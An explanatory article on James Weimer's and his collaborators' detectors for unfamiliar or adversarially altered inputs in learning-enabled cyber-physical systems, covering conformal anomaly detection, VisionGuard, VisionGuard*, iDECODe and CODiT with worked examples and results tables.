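# James Weimer and the runtime detection of unfamiliar inputs in learning-enabled cyber-physical systems

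## What is out-of-distribution detection, and what part has James Weimer had in it?

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising, while a machine-learning model is running, that an input does not resemble the data the model learned from. It matters most in cyber-physical systems, such as cars, drones and insulin pumps, where software senses and acts on the physical world. Many of these systems now contain a learned component, often a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than rules written by an engineer. Zheng, Baruah and Thompson (2026), in *LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, report that such systems are increasingly used in safety-critical fields such as autonomous driving and robotics. James Weimer, a computer scientist at Vanderbilt University, works on their safety, mainly in medical devices. He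 came to Vanderbilt from the University of Pennsylvania, where a group around the computer scientist Insup Lee built several detectors for inputs that a learned component may get wrong.

Statisticians treat training data as draws from a probability distribution. An input from the same distribution is in-distribution, and an input from a different one is out-of-distribution, or OOD. For a steering network trained on clear daytime drives, fog and snow are OOD. Whether an input is OOD depends on the training data, not on how dangerous the situation is, so a harmless patch of odd road paint can be OOD even though a hazardous but familiar junction is not.

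A network's output does not reliably show when this happens. An image classifier typically ends in a softmax step, which turns its raw outputs into positive numbers, one per class, that add up to 1. People read the largest number as the network's confidence. But the list of classes is fixed, so a ten-class network's numbers add up to 1 even when the picture shows none of the ten, and ordinary training does not prevent one of those numbers from being close to 1.

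In *iDECODe*, a 2022 paper, Kaur, Jha and colleagues found that a classifier's low confidence was a poor sign of an OOD input. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had proposed using low confidence as a baseline detection method in 2016. The classifier labelled 91.46% of test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes and cats. With the threshold set to accept 90% of CIFAR-10 images, the method detected about 56% of images from a collection of street-view house numbers.

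In a car or a medical monitor, the inputs also arrive in order, and that order can be unusual. A full recording, such as one drive, is called a trace, and a short run of consecutive frames or readings from it is called a window. In *CODiT*, Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) give the example of a camera that gets stuck and keeps sending the same image, so the window is OOD even though every frame in it is a normal picture of a road.

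Adversarial inputs, which someone alters on purpose to make the model err, are a different problem. In *VisionGuard*, Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) write the attack on an image x as x* = x + δ, where the change δ is too small for a person to notice but makes the classifier mislabel x*. Other attackers change the scene instead of the camera feed, for instance by putting stickers on a stop sign. Confidence is a poor way to detect these attacks too, since networks often misclassify adversarial images with high confidence. An altered image that fools one network may also fool another, so an attacker doesn't need to know the target network's internals.

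Fog occurs naturally, whereas an attacker searches for inputs that fool the model and, if he knows the detector, also evade detection. Adversarial and OOD inputs also differ by definition. In the CODiT paper, Kaur and colleagues imagine a training set that is mostly clean but includes some adversarial images. Another adversarial image of the same kind would be anomalous in the sense of being rare, but it would not be OOD, because the training distribution already includes such images.

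Research on OOD detection often overlaps with research on detecting adversarial attacks. The iDECODe team tested their OOD detector on adversarial images and got good results on digital attacks. But Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues, including Weimer, warn in *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (2023) that detectors built for OOD data or digital attacks may do poorly against physical attacks.

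A detector can err in two ways. A false alarm rejects a normal input, and a missed detection lets an abnormal one through. A detector can easily eliminate false alarms by never firing, or missed detections by always firing. For an OOD detector, the false-alarm rate is the chance that an in-distribution input sets off the alarm. The iDECODe and CODiT papers call this the false detection rate, or FDR, but statisticians usually use FDR to mean the false discovery rate, which is the share of alarms that are false.

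The word "positive" can also confuse readers because its meaning varies between papers. In the VisionGuard paper it means an adversarial image, but in the iDECODe and CODiT papers it means an in-distribution input. A true positive rate of 95% in CODiT therefore corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the share of OOD windows detected is called the "true negative rate".

### From a score to an alarm

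iDECODe and CODiT both build on inductive conformal anomaly detection, a procedure that Rikard Laxhammar and Göran Falkman published in 2015. It adapts conformal prediction, a body of statistics that Vladimir Vovk and others developed for testing whether a new example fits with earlier ones. It works as follows.

1. Split the training data into a proper training set and a calibration set of k examples. The model learns from the proper training set only.
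2. Choose a non-conformity score, a number that is higher the less an input resembles the training data. One option is the error that an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it, makes in the rebuilding. Another uses the input's distance from its nearest neighbours in the proper training set.
3. Compute the score of every calibration example before deployment and store the k results.
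4. When a new input arrives, compute its score and count the calibration scores that are at least as high. The conformal p-value is

   p = (number of calibration scores at least as high + 1) / (k + 1).

5. Raise an alarm if p is below ε, a tolerance that the engineer picks in advance, such as 0.05.

The calibration examples have to stay out of training because a model usually fits its training examples better than new ones from the same source. Scores from the training examples would therefore be too low, and ordinary new inputs would seem unusual by comparison. The split also saves computation. An earlier version of the method had no separate calibration set and recalculated the score of every training example for each new input.

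Suppose k = 1,000 and 19 of the calibration scores are at least as high as the new one. Then p = 20/1,001, or about 0.02, which raises an alarm at ε = 0.05 but not at ε = 0.01. The "+ 1" counts the new input itself, so p is never smaller than 1/(k + 1). If the calibration set is too small, p can't get low enough to raise an alarm. At ε = 0.05, a detector that relies on a single p-value needs at least 20 calibration examples before any input can trigger an alarm.

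The limit on false alarms follows from counting the ranks the new input's score can take. If the new input is in-distribution, and it and the k calibration examples are independent draws from one distribution, then their k + 1 scores are also independent draws from one distribution, because the model is fixed before scoring begins and the same function produces every score. If we ignore ties for now, each score is equally likely to hold any given rank, so the new score takes each of the k + 1 ranks with probability 1/(k + 1).

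Its rank from the top, divided by k + 1, is exactly p. An alarm therefore requires a rank below ε(k + 1). With ⌊ ⌋ for rounding down, at most ⌊ε(k + 1)⌋ ranks qualify, and

P(false alarm) ≤ ⌊ε(k + 1)⌋ / (k + 1) ≤ ε.

In the example with 1,000 calibration scores and ε = 0.05, an input raises an alarm when its score ranks in the top 50 of 1,001, so the false-alarm rate is 4.995%. Kaur and colleagues prove the bound this way for iDECODe, and they refer to a variant with smoothed p-values for tied scores.

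The proof limits false alarms however poor the score is. A detector that ignored its input and drew a score at random would satisfy the bound, but it would catch only about 5% of OOD inputs, the same fraction of normal inputs that it rejects. The catch rate depends entirely on the choice of score, and most of the inventive work in iDECODe and CODiT is in designing the score. The assumption of independent draws also needs care in a moving vehicle, because each camera frame looks much like the one before.

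### Who built which detector

Weimer's detectors are VisionGuard and VisionGuard*, which extends VisionGuard from single images to video. His name comes last on VisionGuard, a position that computer scientists often give to the senior researcher. He is not an author of iDECODe or of the 2022 CODiT paper.

| Detector | Authors | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| VisionGuard (2020) | Kantaros, Carpenter, Park, Ivanov, Jang, Lee, Weimer | Adversarial images, by compressing the image and comparing the classifier's outputs |
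| iDECODe (2022) | Kaur, Jha, Roy, Park, Dobriban, Sokolsky, Lee | Single OOD inputs, by testing how predictably a model responds to transformations |
| CODiT (2022) | Kaur, Sridhar, Park, Jha, Roy, Sokolsky, Lee | OOD windows, by a similar test with changes to the order or speed of frames |
| VisionGuard* (2023) | Kaur, Kantaros, Si, Weimer, Lee | Physically altered objects in video, by a majority vote over frames |

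Credit for the conformal guarantee belongs to the people who wrote the conformal detector papers and to the statisticians they built on. Sharing a grant and a laboratory does not amount to authorship, but the credit is easily blurred because the projects had people and funding in common. Lee is on all four papers, and Ramneet Kaur is first author of both conformal detectors and of VisionGuard. The VisionGuard and iDECODe papers acknowledge the same contract, FA8750-18-C-0090, from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. CODiT (2023), the version for a conference on cyber-physical systems, lists DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory among its funders.

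Weimer's detectors also address adversarial attacks, a problem related to OOD detection but not part of it in the strict sense. VisionGuard* makes this distinction by treating OOD detectors as related work. It also says that a method based on temporal transformations, the idea behind CODiT, did not consider adversarial attacks.

Both lines of work continued after the first papers. A 2021 conference paper, *Real-time detectors for digital and physical adversarial inputs to perception systems*, again has Yiannis Kantaros as first author and Weimer as last. On OOD detection, Yang, Kaur and colleagues worked on conformal detection for autonomous driving in *Memory-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Statistical Guarantees* (2024). Lee was a co-author of that paper, but Weimer was not.

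### Weimer's stated aims

Weimer earned his doctorate in electrical and computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University in 2010. According to his Vanderbilt University staff profile, *James Weimer*, he then held faculty posts at the University of Pennsylvania and the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. At Vanderbilt he is an assistant professor of computer science with a second appointment in biomedical engineering, and he directs the Internet of Medical Things Lab. He also co-founded two device companies: Neuralert, which makes a wristband that detects strokes, and Vasowatch, which works on haemorrhage after childbirth.

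On his Vanderbilt University site, Weimer describes his goal as "safety guarantees and predictable performance" for learning-enabled cyber-physical systems, chiefly medical devices and autonomous vehicles. The obstacles he names are variability that the designer's model leaves out, dataset shifts, anomalies and the limits of sensors. A dataset shift is the OOD problem across a whole stream of data, where the conditions the system meets have drifted from those it learned from. He lists better experimental design, more efficient use of data and new methods of analysis as remedies, so runtime detection is at most one part of his programme.

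The emphasis on experiments is clearest in his CAREER award, a US National Science Foundation grant for early-career faculty. His award runs from April 2024 to March 2029. In the project abstract, CPS-VO's *Career*, Weimer argues that existing design methods for learning-enabled systems need either plenty of clean data or an accurate simulator, and that medical developers have neither. They depend on experiments, which are scarce because of ethical constraints and cost. Yet developers often plan the experiment and design the learned component largely separately, which raises costs and the risk to patients.

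The project is meant to close that gap before, during and after an experiment. Weimer wants experiment designs that suit the assurance a safety-critical system needs. He plans tools that record data during the experiment in a way that exposes tampering. Afterwards, he would combine the new data with historical evidence to support the case that the system is safe.

Vanderbilt University's *Weimer receives NSF CAREER Award to improve safety and efficacy* puts the grant at more than $570,000 and lists two applications, detecting strokes and predicting haemorrhage after childbirth. The stroke detector reads accelerometer data, alerts nurses and adapts to each patient to guarantee a maximum number of false alarms. This guarantee is similar to the conformal bound, but it limits the number of false alarms rather than their probability. A limit on the number may well be more useful to nurses, since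 they have to answer every alarm.

His most recent projects tend to be about security. In May 2024, according to Vanderbilt University's *James Weimer* news page, he and his colleague Kevin Leach won $2 million from ARPA-H, the US agency for advanced health research, to improve the security of software in devices such as insulin pumps and pacemakers. Another ARPA-H project followed in February 2026, with up to $7 million for a system that finds and tests fixes for vulnerable hospital equipment without disrupting clinical work. Himanshu Neema leads it, and Weimer is one of two co-principal investigators.

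In Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt researchers receive funding for ARPA-H UPGRADE project to protect medical devices* (2026), Weimer explains that hospitals own thousands of devices with very different hardware and software. The team will use large language models to build virtual replicas of these devices from public source code and user manuals, so engineers can test a patch on a replica before installing it on a device in use.

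## How do Weimer's own detectors recognise manipulated images?

VisionGuard runs a classifier on the same picture twice, once as it arrived and once after a change that should not matter, and raises an alarm if the two outputs differ too much. The VisionGuard paper, later retitled *Real-Time Detectors for Digital and Physical Adversarial Inputs to Perception Systems* (Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020), bases this method on the observation that adversarial images are fragile. A network can usually still recognise an ordinary photograph of a cat after mild compression, but an attacker's alteration often depends on fine detail that compression removes, so the network's output changes.

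The procedure has four steps.

1. Feed the image x to the classifier and keep the softmax output g, the list of class probabilities.
2. Apply a transformation that leaves the true label alone. Against digital attacks the team uses JPEG compression at quality 92, which discards very little. Against stickers on road signs it raises the brightness, which makes black stickers fainter.
3. Feed the transformed image x′ to the same classifier and keep its output g′.
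4. Measure how far apart g and g′ are, and raise an alarm if the result reaches a threshold τ.

The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For two lists of probabilities over the same classes c, it is

D(g, g′) = Σ g_c ln(g_c / g′_c), summed over all classes c.

It is zero when the lists match, and it grows when classes that are likely under g become unlikely under g′. Swapping the two lists usually changes the value, so VisionGuard computes both directions and takes the smaller:

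J = min(D(g, g′), D(g′, g)).

Suppose a classifier distinguishes only stop signs from speed limits. It gives a picture probabilities of 0.99 for "stop sign" and 0.01 for "speed limit", which change to 0.60 and 0.40 after the picture is brightened. Then D(g, g′) = 0.99 ln(0.99/0.60) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.40), or about 0.46, and the other direction gives about 1.18. J is the smaller of the two, 0.46. This is just above the τ of 0.43 that the team used for one of its road-sign classifiers, so the detector raises an alarm even though "stop sign" is still the top answer. If the first probability had fallen only from 0.99 to 0.95, J would have been about 0.02.

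Taking the smaller divergence was probably a mistake. Nesti, Biondi and Buttazzo (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples by Input Transformations, Defense Perturbations, and Voting*, tested the same design on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and got significantly better accuracy with the larger one. They attribute this to the two directions differing more for adversarial images than for normal ones, as in the example above. The VisionGuard* team knew of this result but kept the smaller value for consistency with the first paper.

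### Where the threshold comes from

To set τ, an engineer makes attacked versions of a set of clean images and scores both sets. At each possible τ, the detector catches some share of the attacked images and wrongly flags some share of the clean ones. Plotting these two shares against each other for every τ gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve, the AUROC, is the chance that the detector scores a random attacked image above a random clean one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Kantaros and colleagues choose the τ whose point on the curve is nearest the corner where the detector catches every attack and flags no clean images.

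With this rule, the engineer reads the false-alarm rate off the curve afterwards instead of fixing it in advance, so the rate has no guaranteed bound. A different mix of attacks would change both τ and the rate. The rule also treats a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad, which they rarely are on a road.

J could serve as a non-conformity score, and a conformal threshold on it would give the usual bound on false alarms. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold of a different adversarial-image detector this way, without needing any attacked images.

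### Results on digital attacks

The team compared VisionGuard with two other detectors on images whose pixels an attack had slightly altered. MagNet rebuilds each image with an autoencoder and compares the classifier's outputs for the original and rebuilt versions. The other, a density-based detector, estimates how typical the classifier's internal response to an image is, compared with its responses to training images. The table gives AUROCs for the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) attack at its strongest setting and the Carlini-Wagner attack at one setting. MNIST is a set of small images of handwritten digits.

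| Images | Attack | VisionGuard | MagNet | Density-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 57.1% | 51.6% | 92.0% |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 96.3% | 95.7% | 88.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 76.9% | 85.5% | 89.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 87.2% | 90.0% | 89.6% |
| ImageNet | FGSM | 99.8% | no result | 47.4% |
| ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner | 97.9% | no result | 54.9% |

VisionGuard's results only partly support the team's conclusion that it outperforms similar defences. It had the highest AUROC in 8 of the 13 attack settings on MNIST and in none of the 13 on CIFAR-10. It did well on a random sample of 2,000 ImageNet images, with AUROCs from 85.6% to 99.8%, but it had no serious competitor there because MagNet's autoencoder had not finished training after two weeks and the density-based detector performed close to chance.

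VisionGuard's clear advantage is convenience. It needs no training and stores nothing, whereas the density-based detector needed about 4.8 gigabytes for ImageNet. VisionGuard took 0.08 seconds to check an ImageNet picture. A car's camera running at 55 frames per second takes 4.4 frames in that time, so VisionGuard could check about every fifth frame. Kantaros and colleagues give the figure as every twelfth frame because they invert the calculation.

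An odd definition of "adversarial" also affects the AUROCs. The team counted every attacked image as adversarial, even if the attack had failed, along with any clean image the classifier mislabelled. The ImageNet classifier labels 73.4% of clean images correctly, so roughly a quarter of the clean images went into the adversarial group. The AUROC therefore partly measures how well VisionGuard detects ordinary classifier mistakes, which may well be useful in a car but is different from detecting attacks.

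In another test, the team added random noise to clean images, and VisionGuard could not tell the noisy images from the originals (AUROCs between 44.62% and 55.35%). Kantaros and colleagues infer that dust on a lens will not cause false alarms, but strictly the result shows only that noisy images set off the alarm about as often as clean ones. It also shows that VisionGuard is far from being an OOD detector, since the noisy images differed from the training data and it did not distinguish them from clean ones.

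### Stickers on road signs

Kantaros and colleagues (2021) presented a version with a partly different author list at a conference in May. It adds physical attacks but drops a brief test against an attacker who knows about the detector. For the new experiments, the team photographed stop, yield and 35 mph signs, with and without stickers designed to fool a sign classifier. The resulting dataset, AdvNet, has 2,645 clean and 4,007 attacked images.

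JPEG compression did poorly on stickers, with an AUROC of 66.37% for LISA-CNN, a classifier of American signs. Brightening the image raised this to 89.43%, against 81.56% for the density-based detector. One way of shrinking the image scored 27.13%, far worse than guessing. The team calls VisionGuard "attack-agnostic", and it does work without advance knowledge of the particular attack. But someone still has to choose the transformation, and one that works well for altered pixels can do poorly on stickers.

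The 2021 version also includes a drive-by test on frames that other researchers had filmed from a moving car. VisionGuard perfectly separated 33 clean images from 42 attacked ones. The density-based detector scored 99.63% on the same frames, so the test was probably too easy to distinguish the two detectors' performance.

### Voting over video frames

A car approaching a stop sign photographs it many times, so a detector can tolerate a wrong verdict on one image. VisionGuard* runs VisionGuard on each recent frame that shows the sign and raises an alarm if at least half of the verdicts are "adversarial". The engineer chooses T, the number of past frames to use. In the VisionGuard* paper, Kaur and colleagues assume that perfect tracking software has already picked out the frames containing the same object.

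They also derive a condition under which the vote is more reliable than a single verdict. Let p̂ be the probability that VisionGuard is right about one frame, and let L be the number of frames that vote. Suppose that p̂ is above 0.5 and that the verdicts are independent. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent results can stray from its expected value, then gives

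P(the vote is wrong) ≤ 2 exp(−L(2p̂ − 1)²/2).

The vote is better than a single frame if this is less than 1 − p̂, the chance that a single verdict is wrong. Solving for L gives

L > 2[ln 2 − ln(1 − p̂)] / (2p̂ − 1)².

The right-hand side of the formula is about 80.5 frames for p̂ = 0.6 and about 9.4 for p̂ = 0.9. The caption to the paper's graph gives 40.24 and 4.69, about half of each, so the caption's values seem to omit the formula's leading factor of 2.

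If the verdicts are independent, the condition is sufficient but far from necessary, since it requires more frames than are needed. At p̂ = 0.9, three frames would be enough, because a best-of-three vote is right with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972. The condition gives no guarantee if the verdicts are not independent.

VisionGuard's verdicts on neighbouring video frames are not independent, because at 30 frames per second successive frames show the same sign in the same light from almost the same distance and angle. Glare that causes a wrong verdict in one frame will probably cause one in the next. If the car is standing still, 81 frames may provide no more information than one. Even if the correlation between every pair of verdicts were 0.5, the share of correct verdicts among 81 frames would vary about as much as it does among two independent ones.

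To test the vote, Kaur and colleagues filmed clean and stickered signs with a smartphone, starting on average 15 metres away. They chose τ = 0.43 for LISA-CNN. On AdvNet, this setting caught 80% of attacks with 19% false alarms. For comparison, they built a second voting detector around the Mahalanobis detector, which other researchers had designed for OOD data and digital attacks. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far a network's internal response lies from the average response for the nearest class, allowing for how much the training examples vary. The table shows the percentage of frames that each detector classified correctly.

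| Sign | VisionGuard*, one frame | T = 30 | All past frames | Mahalanobis, one frame | T = 30 | All past frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop | 87.4 | 90.4 | 93.0 | 97.4 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Clean speed limit | 85.4 | 95.8 | 98.6 | 72.0 | 93.8 | 99.2 |
| Clean yield | 92.6 | 100 | 100 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 60.0 |
| Attacked stop | 97.3 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 83.7 | 95.2 | 98.3 |
| Attacked speed limit | 95.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 82.2 | 98.4 | 99.2 |
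| Attacked yield | 86.3 | 90.2 | 83.3 | 34.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

Voting mostly improves VisionGuard's accuracy. On clean stop signs, accuracy rises from 87.4% to 93%, which still leaves false alarms on 7% of frames. On attacked yield signs, it rises from 86.3% to 90.2% but falls to 83.3% when the vote includes every past frame. This may be because the figures are averages over several videos. If VisionGuard is wrong about most frames of one video, a long vote makes it wrong about nearly all of them. Accuracy fell further for a third detector in the study, which smooths away noise and checks whether the label changes. On attacked speed limit signs, it was right about roughly 34% of single frames, but only 11.2% after a vote over all frames.

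Kaur and colleagues conclude that VisionGuard* beats the Mahalanobis version on speed limit and yield signs. It is far ahead on yield signs, but on speed limit signs it is ahead only for single frames. When the result is a vote across all frames, the Mahalanobis version is slightly ahead on both clean and attacked speed limit signs. The team also set the detectors' thresholds with different priorities. The Mahalanobis detector would have had a false-alarm rate of about 45% if set to catch 80% of attacks on AdvNet, so they settled for catching 50% with 8% false alarms. AUROC is the fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on the threshold. On AdvNet it is 89.43% for VisionGuard and 81.2% for the Mahalanobis detector.

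Tests with a second classifier, trained on German road signs, show that a threshold can work much less well on new footage. On AdvNet, the chosen τ caught 95% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 4%. On single frames from the new videos of stop signs, VisionGuard caught 77.2% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 14.2%, although the stickers followed the same procedure in both cases. Voting over all frames raised the detection rate to 97.2% and lowered the false-alarm rate to 7%.

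### If the attacker knows about the detector

All these figures are based on the assumption that the attacker knows the classifier but not the detector. Kantaros and colleagues defend this partly by arguing that an attack that fools both would take too long to compute while a car is moving. The argument is reasonable for tampering with a live camera feed, but weak for the stickers that VisionGuard* is meant to detect, because an attacker can prepare those in advance.

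Similar defences have performed poorly in later tests when the attacker prepared for them. Nesti and colleagues found that their transformation-based detector did very well against ordinary attacks, but that some transformations did worse than chance against attackers who anticipated them. Preparing for three transformations also weakened the others, including changes in brightness. They did not test JPEG compression. *DRIFT* (2025) tested JPEG as a way to clean images rather than to detect attacks, and the classifier labelled almost none of the attacked images correctly once the attacker allowed for the compression. *GraphRectify* (2026) describes this pattern as common among detectors of adversarial images.

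Nesti and colleagues also propose a remedy, which adds a fixed pattern to every incoming image, computed to make prepared attacks fragile again, and combines the votes of three networks. Detection recovered in their tests, even when the attacker built a substitute pattern and prepared for it. But the defence depends on keeping the data behind the real pattern secret from attackers for as long as the system is in use.

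Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a deeper reason to doubt claims of robust detection. The paper proves that a detector robust to any change up to size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to changes up to ε/2. Given a suspicious image, the classifier searches within ε/2 of it for an image that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. If the suspicious image was changed by at most ε/2, the search succeeds because the clean original is within that distance. Any image it finds is at most ε from the original, where a robust detector accepts only correct labels. The search may take too long to be practical, but the proof is a good test of whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known.

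The VisionGuard papers make no claim about informed attackers, so the theorem does not contradict their results. But it implies that building a version of VisionGuard that withstands every small change an informed attacker might try would be about as hard as building a classifier that such changes could not fool.

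## How do iDECODe and CODiT detect unfamiliar inputs?

Like VisionGuard, iDECODe and CODiT transform an input and check how a neural network responds. VisionGuard uses the system's existing classifier, while the two OOD detectors use a network that has learned how its output should change under a particular set of transformations. This learned behavior tends to hold for data like the training data and fail for other data, so the network's errors can serve as a non-conformity score.

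The technical name for the property is equivariance. A function f is equivariant to a transformation g if changing the input by g changes the output in a known way, g′:

f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)).

If g′ leaves the output unchanged, f is invariant to g. For example, a pet classifier should be invariant to a slight tilt of the image, because tilting an image of a cat doesn't change which animal it shows.

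Some networks have equivariance built in. A convolutional network slides the same small filters over the whole image, so shifting the image shifts the network's internal response in the same way, whatever the picture shows. This doesn't help detect OOD inputs, because it holds for them too. Equivariance that a network learns from training examples may not hold for every input, and Kaur and colleagues designed iDECODe expecting it to fail more often on unfamiliar data.

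### iDECODe's score for a single input

For an input x, a model M and a transformation g, iDECODe's basic score is

L[M(g(x)), g′M(x)].

Here M(g(x)) is the model's output for the transformed input, g′M(x) is the output it should give, and L measures the gap between them.

For photographs, the model predicts the transformation g that was applied to an image, and the score is the error in that prediction. In the main experiments, g combines a change of scale of up to 20%, a rotation by a multiple of 90° and small shifts of the four corners. For sounds, the model is an ordinary classifier trained to give the same label when part of a recording is masked. Its output should not change, so the score is the squared difference between its outputs before and after masking.

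VisionGuard's measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, did relatively poorly as L when the iDECODe team tried it on softmax outputs. They suggest that a familiar image gives a low divergence because the model has learned to respond consistently, but that an OOD image can too, because the model may spread its probabilities almost evenly before and after the transformation. Suppose a two-class classifier's output for a familiar image moves from (0.98, 0.02) to (0.97, 0.03), a divergence of about 0.0019. If its output for an OOD image moves from (0.52, 0.48) to (0.50, 0.50), the divergence is only about 0.0008, so the OOD image looks more normal than the familiar one.

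The same objection seems to apply to the squared difference that the team used for sounds, which is also close to zero whenever the two outputs nearly match. Having the model guess the transformation avoids this problem because uncertainty about the transformation raises the score. For example, if a model has to choose among four rotations and gives each a probability of 0.25, its cross-entropy error (minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer) is ln 4, or about 1.39.

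A single transformation is a noisy test, since an OOD image may happen to respond as a normal one would. iDECODe therefore draws n transformations at random and adds up the errors:

F(x) = Σ L[M(gᵢ(x)), gᵢ′M(x)], summed over i = 1, …, n.

iDECODe applies a separate set of n random transformations to each calibration image, so its total is computed the same way as the new image's. It then ranks the new image's total, F(x), among the calibration totals to get a conformal p-value, and raises an alarm if that p-value is below ε. Because iDECODe computes the totals before ranking them, each input has only one p-value, and the usual proof of the false-alarm bound applies. In a check with 1,000 calibration images, the measured false-alarm rate stayed within ε on average.

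### iDECODe's results

The team trained the model on CIFAR-10 and tested whether iDECODe could distinguish those images from images in five other collections. The table gives AUROCs for one, five and twenty transformations, and for the baseline that relies on low softmax confidence. SVHN contains street-view house numbers, CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 other classes, and LSUN and Places365 mostly contain photographs of scenes.

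| OOD images | n = 1 | n = 5 | n = 20 | Softmax baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 92.86% | 95.70% | 96.50% | 87.86% |
| LSUN | 79.47% | 85.98% | 87.94% | 89.90% |
| ImageNet | 82.21% | 87.97% | 89.58% | 87.32% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.60% | 78.04% | 79.92% | 83.13% |
| Places365 | 96.87% | 99.98% | 99.97% | 83.48% |

Using five transformations instead of one improves iDECODe's detection on every collection. With the threshold set to accept 90% of CIFAR-10 images, iDECODe with five transformations detects 93.81% of house numbers, compared with about 56% for the baseline.

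CIFAR-100 is the most informative failure because its images most resemble the training data. Even with twenty transformations, iDECODe's AUROC stays below the baseline's. A model that has learned which way up cats and lorries go can probably also tell which way up a fox or a tractor goes, so its equivariance carries over to the new classes and the score stays low. The near-perfect result on Places365 is harder to explain, because LSUN also shows scenes and iDECODe does much worse on it. The gap may come more from how the images were resized than from what they show.

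In another test, Kaur and colleagues trained a model on one CIFAR-10 class at a time and treated the other nine as OOD. iDECODe's mean AUROC was 91.19%, against 90.1% for the best earlier method, which also has a model predict rotations and shifts. Using a single transformation gave 90.82%, so summing over five added little here. When the team repeated the test on the 20 broad groups of CIFAR-100, another method, CSI, did better on most of them. Unlike iDECODe, CSI needs to train on heavily altered images as stand-ins for OOD data and offers no bound on false alarms.

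The results on sound are weak. The team divided 20 classes of everyday noises into four sets, trained a classifier on one set at a time and treated the other three as OOD. With twenty transformations, the mean AUROC was 60.09%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The paper describes this as state of the art, which is true only because the softmax baseline scored 55.32%.

iDECODe did much better on adversarial images. Across four kinds of digital attack on two CIFAR-10 classifiers, its AUROC ranged from 95.0% to 96.6%. It was the best detector on the DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks, while some detectors that had trained on FGSM images beat it on FGSM. The attacks targeted the classifiers rather than iDECODe's own model, so these figures, like VisionGuard's, say little about an attacker who knows about the detector.

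### How CODiT judges a window

CODiT applies the same idea to time-series data. Its input is a window, which in the driving tests is 16 consecutive video frames. Fog is visible in any one of those frames, but a skid may not be, because a skidding car can look like a car taking a bend in a single frame. Kaur and colleagues call an OOD window a temporal OOD if it would pass as normal with its frames shuffled.

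The model learns to recognise five ways of treating a window:

- Double speed skips every second frame.
- Shuffle puts the frames in random order.
- Reverse plays them backwards.
- Periodic plays only the second half backwards.
- Identity leaves the window alone.

CODiT applies one of the five transformations at random and has the model predict which one it was. The non-conformity score is the cross-entropy error of that prediction. The score is about 0.11 if the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 if it gives the right answer 0.1.

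A camera stuck on one image shows why this can work. All 16 frames are identical, so the window looks the same whether CODiT shuffles it, reverses it or leaves it alone. The model therefore can't identify the transformation, and its score averages at least ln 5 (about 1.61) over the five transformations, whatever probabilities it gives. But a car waiting at an empty junction would also produce nearly identical frames, so the training and calibration drives need to include periods when the car is stationary.

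The set of transformations affects performance. On footage of skidding cars, CODiT's AUROC was 90.78% with all five transformations and between 84.78% and 87.67% with three, depending on which three.

### Combining several p-values

Overlapping windows from one drive are too alike to count as independent calibration examples. CODiT therefore takes one random window from each calibration trace, which makes the calibration set very small. With 13 calibration traces, the lowest possible p-value is 1/14, or about 0.071, which is too high to trigger an alarm at ε = 0.05.

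CODiT gets round this by repeating the test n times, each time with a new random transformation and a new random choice of calibration windows. It then combines the n p-values with a formula due to the statistician Ronald Fisher. Let t be their product, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. The combined value is

t × Σ (−ln t)ⁱ / i!, summed over i = 0, …, n − 1,

and CODiT raises an alarm if this is below ε.

Multiplying numbers below 1 gives a small result even for a normal window, so the product of the p-values is not enough on its own. Fisher's formula gives the probability that n independent p-values from a normal input would have a product of t or less. For n = 2, if each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the product is at most t in two cases. The first is that p₁ is at most t, which has probability t. The second is that p₁ is larger than t but p₂ is at most t/p₁, which has probability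 t ln(1/t) after averaging over p₁. The total is t(1 − ln t). Two unremarkable p-values of 0.5 therefore have a product of 0.25 but a combined p-value of about 0.60.

Two p-values of 1/14 have a product of 1/196 and combine to (1 + ln 196)/196, or about 0.032. This is low enough to trigger an alarm at ε = 0.05, although neither p-value could do so alone. The calculation requires the p-values to be independent, which is doubtful when they all describe the same window.

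iDECODe adds up the errors and ranks the total once, whereas CODiT ranks each error separately and combines the ranks. Detection improves with n, but so does the cost. One pass through the model took about 0.003 seconds, so the 20 passes that the team used in the main driving tests would take about 0.06 seconds one after another. That is slightly less than VisionGuard needed for one ImageNet picture.

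### Simulated weather

For the weather tests, the team recorded drives in clear daylight in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They used 20 for training, 13 for calibration and 27 for testing. They made the OOD drives by using image-editing software to add gradually intensifying rain, fog, snow or darkness to the same 27 test drives.

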